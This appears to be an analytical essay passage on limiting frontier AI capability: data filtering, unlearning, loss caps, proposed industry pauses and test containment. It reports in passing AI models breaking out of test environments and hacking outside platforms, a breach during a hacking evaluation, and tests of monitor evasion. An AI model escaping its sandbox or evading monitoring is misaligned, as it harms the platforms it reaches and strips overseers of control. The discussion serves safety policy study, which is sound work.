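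Removing one dangerous ability would be more useful than weakening the whole model, because it would widen the window. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models did badly on tests of that knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not fully restore the knowledge, while safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

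The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Filtering is also hard to use as a correction, because the developer has to do it before pretraining. The experiment shows that filtering can keep one kind of knowledge low, but not that it can set an ability at a chosen level. Hacking may be harder to limit this way than biology, because it draws on general coding and reasoning, which a developer can't filter out of a model that is supposed to do research.

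Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but they often seem to hide it instead. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models on some of the facts that developers had tried to remove, then tested them on other such facts. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly unlocked models with fine-tuning. A low score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the ability.

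In April 2026, Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7, it had experimented with reducing the model's hacking ability relative to its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the experiment achieved. To measure that, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a second version trained in the same way but without the attempted reduction.

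Limits on tools and tokens don't change the model's weights, and they are quick to apply and easy to adjust and test. AISI's results suggest that a tight token limit would greatly limit a model's hacking ability, and it might also widen the window if research judgement depends less on a large token budget than hacking does. But such limits give no protection once somebody else controls the weights.

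### Proposals to stop at a level

In late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply to several companies. Pachocki, whose proposal came first, wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to reading models' chains of thought (passage quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit in the same way.

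*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Pachocki doesn't give a number for the first limit. Stopping at a limit would be fairly easy if it were only on loss, because loss falls gradually during a run and the developer can measure it at any time.

A company that tests only finished models could still miss a narrow target. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the November model, to 0.732. Two more steps of that size would bring it to 0.703 and then 0.674, so OpenAI would not test a model between 0.70 and 0.68, the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. Testing intermediate checkpoints would solve this, as long as OpenAI post-trained them well enough to bring out those abilities.

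Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards before each increase. Altman added that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

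This is close to the idea of a capability window whose upper limit rises as safeguards improve. But a limit set relative to people requires measuring how far a model surpasses them, and METR's comparisons with skilled people give only a lower bound once a model is better than they are.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also wants a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before a model with significantly greater capabilities can help improve later ones. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei opposes a general pause,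 which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

A waiting period gives people time to test a model before it is used to work on capabilities, where it could make the next step larger, but it doesn't cap the model's capability. At 29 index points a year, 60 to 90 days corresponds to about 5 to 7 points, so the AI systems working on capabilities would be roughly that far behind the newest one. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "significantly greater". A company that improved its model by 1.7 points at a time might never trigger the rule, even though testing along the way depends on small steps.

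Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement. The wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls the idea promising but far too weak alone, because he expects that aligning superintelligent AI with high confidence would require many years of slower progress. These estimates are very uncertain, since the AI Futures Project had to revise the same modelling sharply in November.

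### The pauses so far

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, a wait of 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones. If Anthropic continues this practice, Lifland's model gives a delay of about two weeks for automated AI research and four weeks for white-collar work. Two weeks may be enough for automated tests, but people would need much longer to find out what a new model can do on research projects that last for weeks.

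The company also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

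Lifland's model estimates that the six-week delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can keep post-training its existing models. Pretraining will then benefit from whatever the company has learned.

OpenAI came closer to stopping at an alert level in August, when it restricted Astra after early signs of a dangerous hacking ability. But it kept working on other models and later released Astra. Both companies have shown that they will interrupt work on a strong model for some weeks, though neither has yet kept its models within a target capability range for as long as an alignment research project might take.

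### Whether loss is a good limit

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but objects to using it as a limit for three reasons. One is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate. The other two are about how companies would respond to a cap.

A company could make its loss look worse and give up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several methods from Kaplan's post, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, or testing on data formatted differently from the training data. The model could be just as strong after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss, so nobody would complain. Kaplan argues that making a model's index score look worse is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors could catch the lie.

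That argument seems a little too favourable to the index. A company could also get a low score by testing its model with a small token budget or a poor scaffold, without making the product worse. Outside evaluators would have to run the tests, with enough access and compute to elicit the model's abilities properly. Kaplan wants such evaluators inside the companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to have them.

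Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also expects that companies could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to game than the perplexity of a pretrained model, but agrees that a company could trivially game perplexity by sabotaging its results on a particular dataset.

Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies toward reinforcement learning. They could train a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and use far more reinforcement learning on it, or move next-word prediction into the later stage, where the cap wouldn't count it. Kaplan considers heavier reliance on reinforcement learning more dangerous because it amplifies faulty rewards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.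 A cap on loss could therefore leave a model's overall capability unchanged but make the model harder to trust, which lowers the top of the window.

Davidmanheim objects that average loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its models have a lower average loss even when their predictions are equally good. Suppose the losses on a passage add up to 700 for two companies' models. If one company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,400, the average losses are 0.70 and 0.50. If both companies had to keep their average loss at or above 0.68, the first could keep training and the second would already be below the limit.

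Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment was easy and that they weren't making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly about fairness, because rivals shouldn't have to explain why a good-faith proposal needs adjusting. The technical problem looks like the easiest of these problems to fix.

Loss still has advantages as an early signal. It summarises broad ability in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, stays informative when models get very good. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which Pachocki regards as a potentially risky stage. An unusually low loss can be a reason to slow down and test for abilities that nobody has tested yet, even if it doesn't predict the final index score within a few points.

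It is also a better signal than training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than that in any single run. If so, its models could go well above a capability window without reaching the legal threshold.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index for the post-trained model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination fits the success condition better than a single limit does, because the index helps place the model in the window, the monitoring tests help set the window's upper limit, and the research measures give some warning that the next step may be larger than the last.

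### Rivals, and progress during a stop

Stopping to test slows a developer down. At 29 points a year, a 2-point step takes about 25 days. A developer that stops for two weeks after each step slows to about 19 points a year, and after a year it is 10 points behind a rival that kept going. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On these numbers, a developer that stops to test would lose a three-month lead in a little over eight months. Companies that followed a common rule on testing stops would not fall behind one another because of them. But Amodei also says that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so if only American companies followed the rule, they would eventually lose that lead in the same way.

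Research also continues during a stop at a capability level. Lorica relays Anthropic's point that, with pretraining capped, companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument and adds that a thief could also take the accumulated methods. If methods improve during a three-month stop at the recent rate of 29 points a year, the next full-sized model could be 7 points stronger than the last before the developer adds any compute. The developer would need to restart with a deliberately weaker model, which companies may not want to do after waiting three months.

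Lifland and Stein-Perlman therefore prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This would slow the discovery of new methods and so keep later steps smaller. It wouldn't determine where a developer should stop, and companies would have to let someone check what they use their chips for. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a problem for every plan to raise limits over time.

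### Use inside the company before testing ends

A developer may start using a model long before it has finished testing the model. The November model at 186.3 is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, and the public has no access to it. Developers following safety plans that rely on AI researchers would also use them mostly internally, so tests that finish just before a public release would come too late. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only the internal use of a model to improve later models. A model that does other work in those two weeks may still have access to the company's code and computers.

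A developer can discover that a model has overshot the target only by running it, so testing is also a kind of use. The model is usually tested with tools and with few refusals, because weak elicitation would hide the overshoot. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recounts that AI models broke out of test environments in 2026 and hacked outside platforms such as Hugging Face. dprkay links to a report on a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, during an evaluation of models' hacking skills.

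The test environment therefore has to be isolated well enough to contain the most capable model that one step could produce, which may be more capable than the developer can safely put to work. If the last tested model scored 155, with a possible measurement error of 3.4 points, a step of 6 and an elicitation gap of 4.5, the developer should prepare to contain a model at about 169. It has to do this before taking the step, when no score so far indicates that such strong precautions are necessary.
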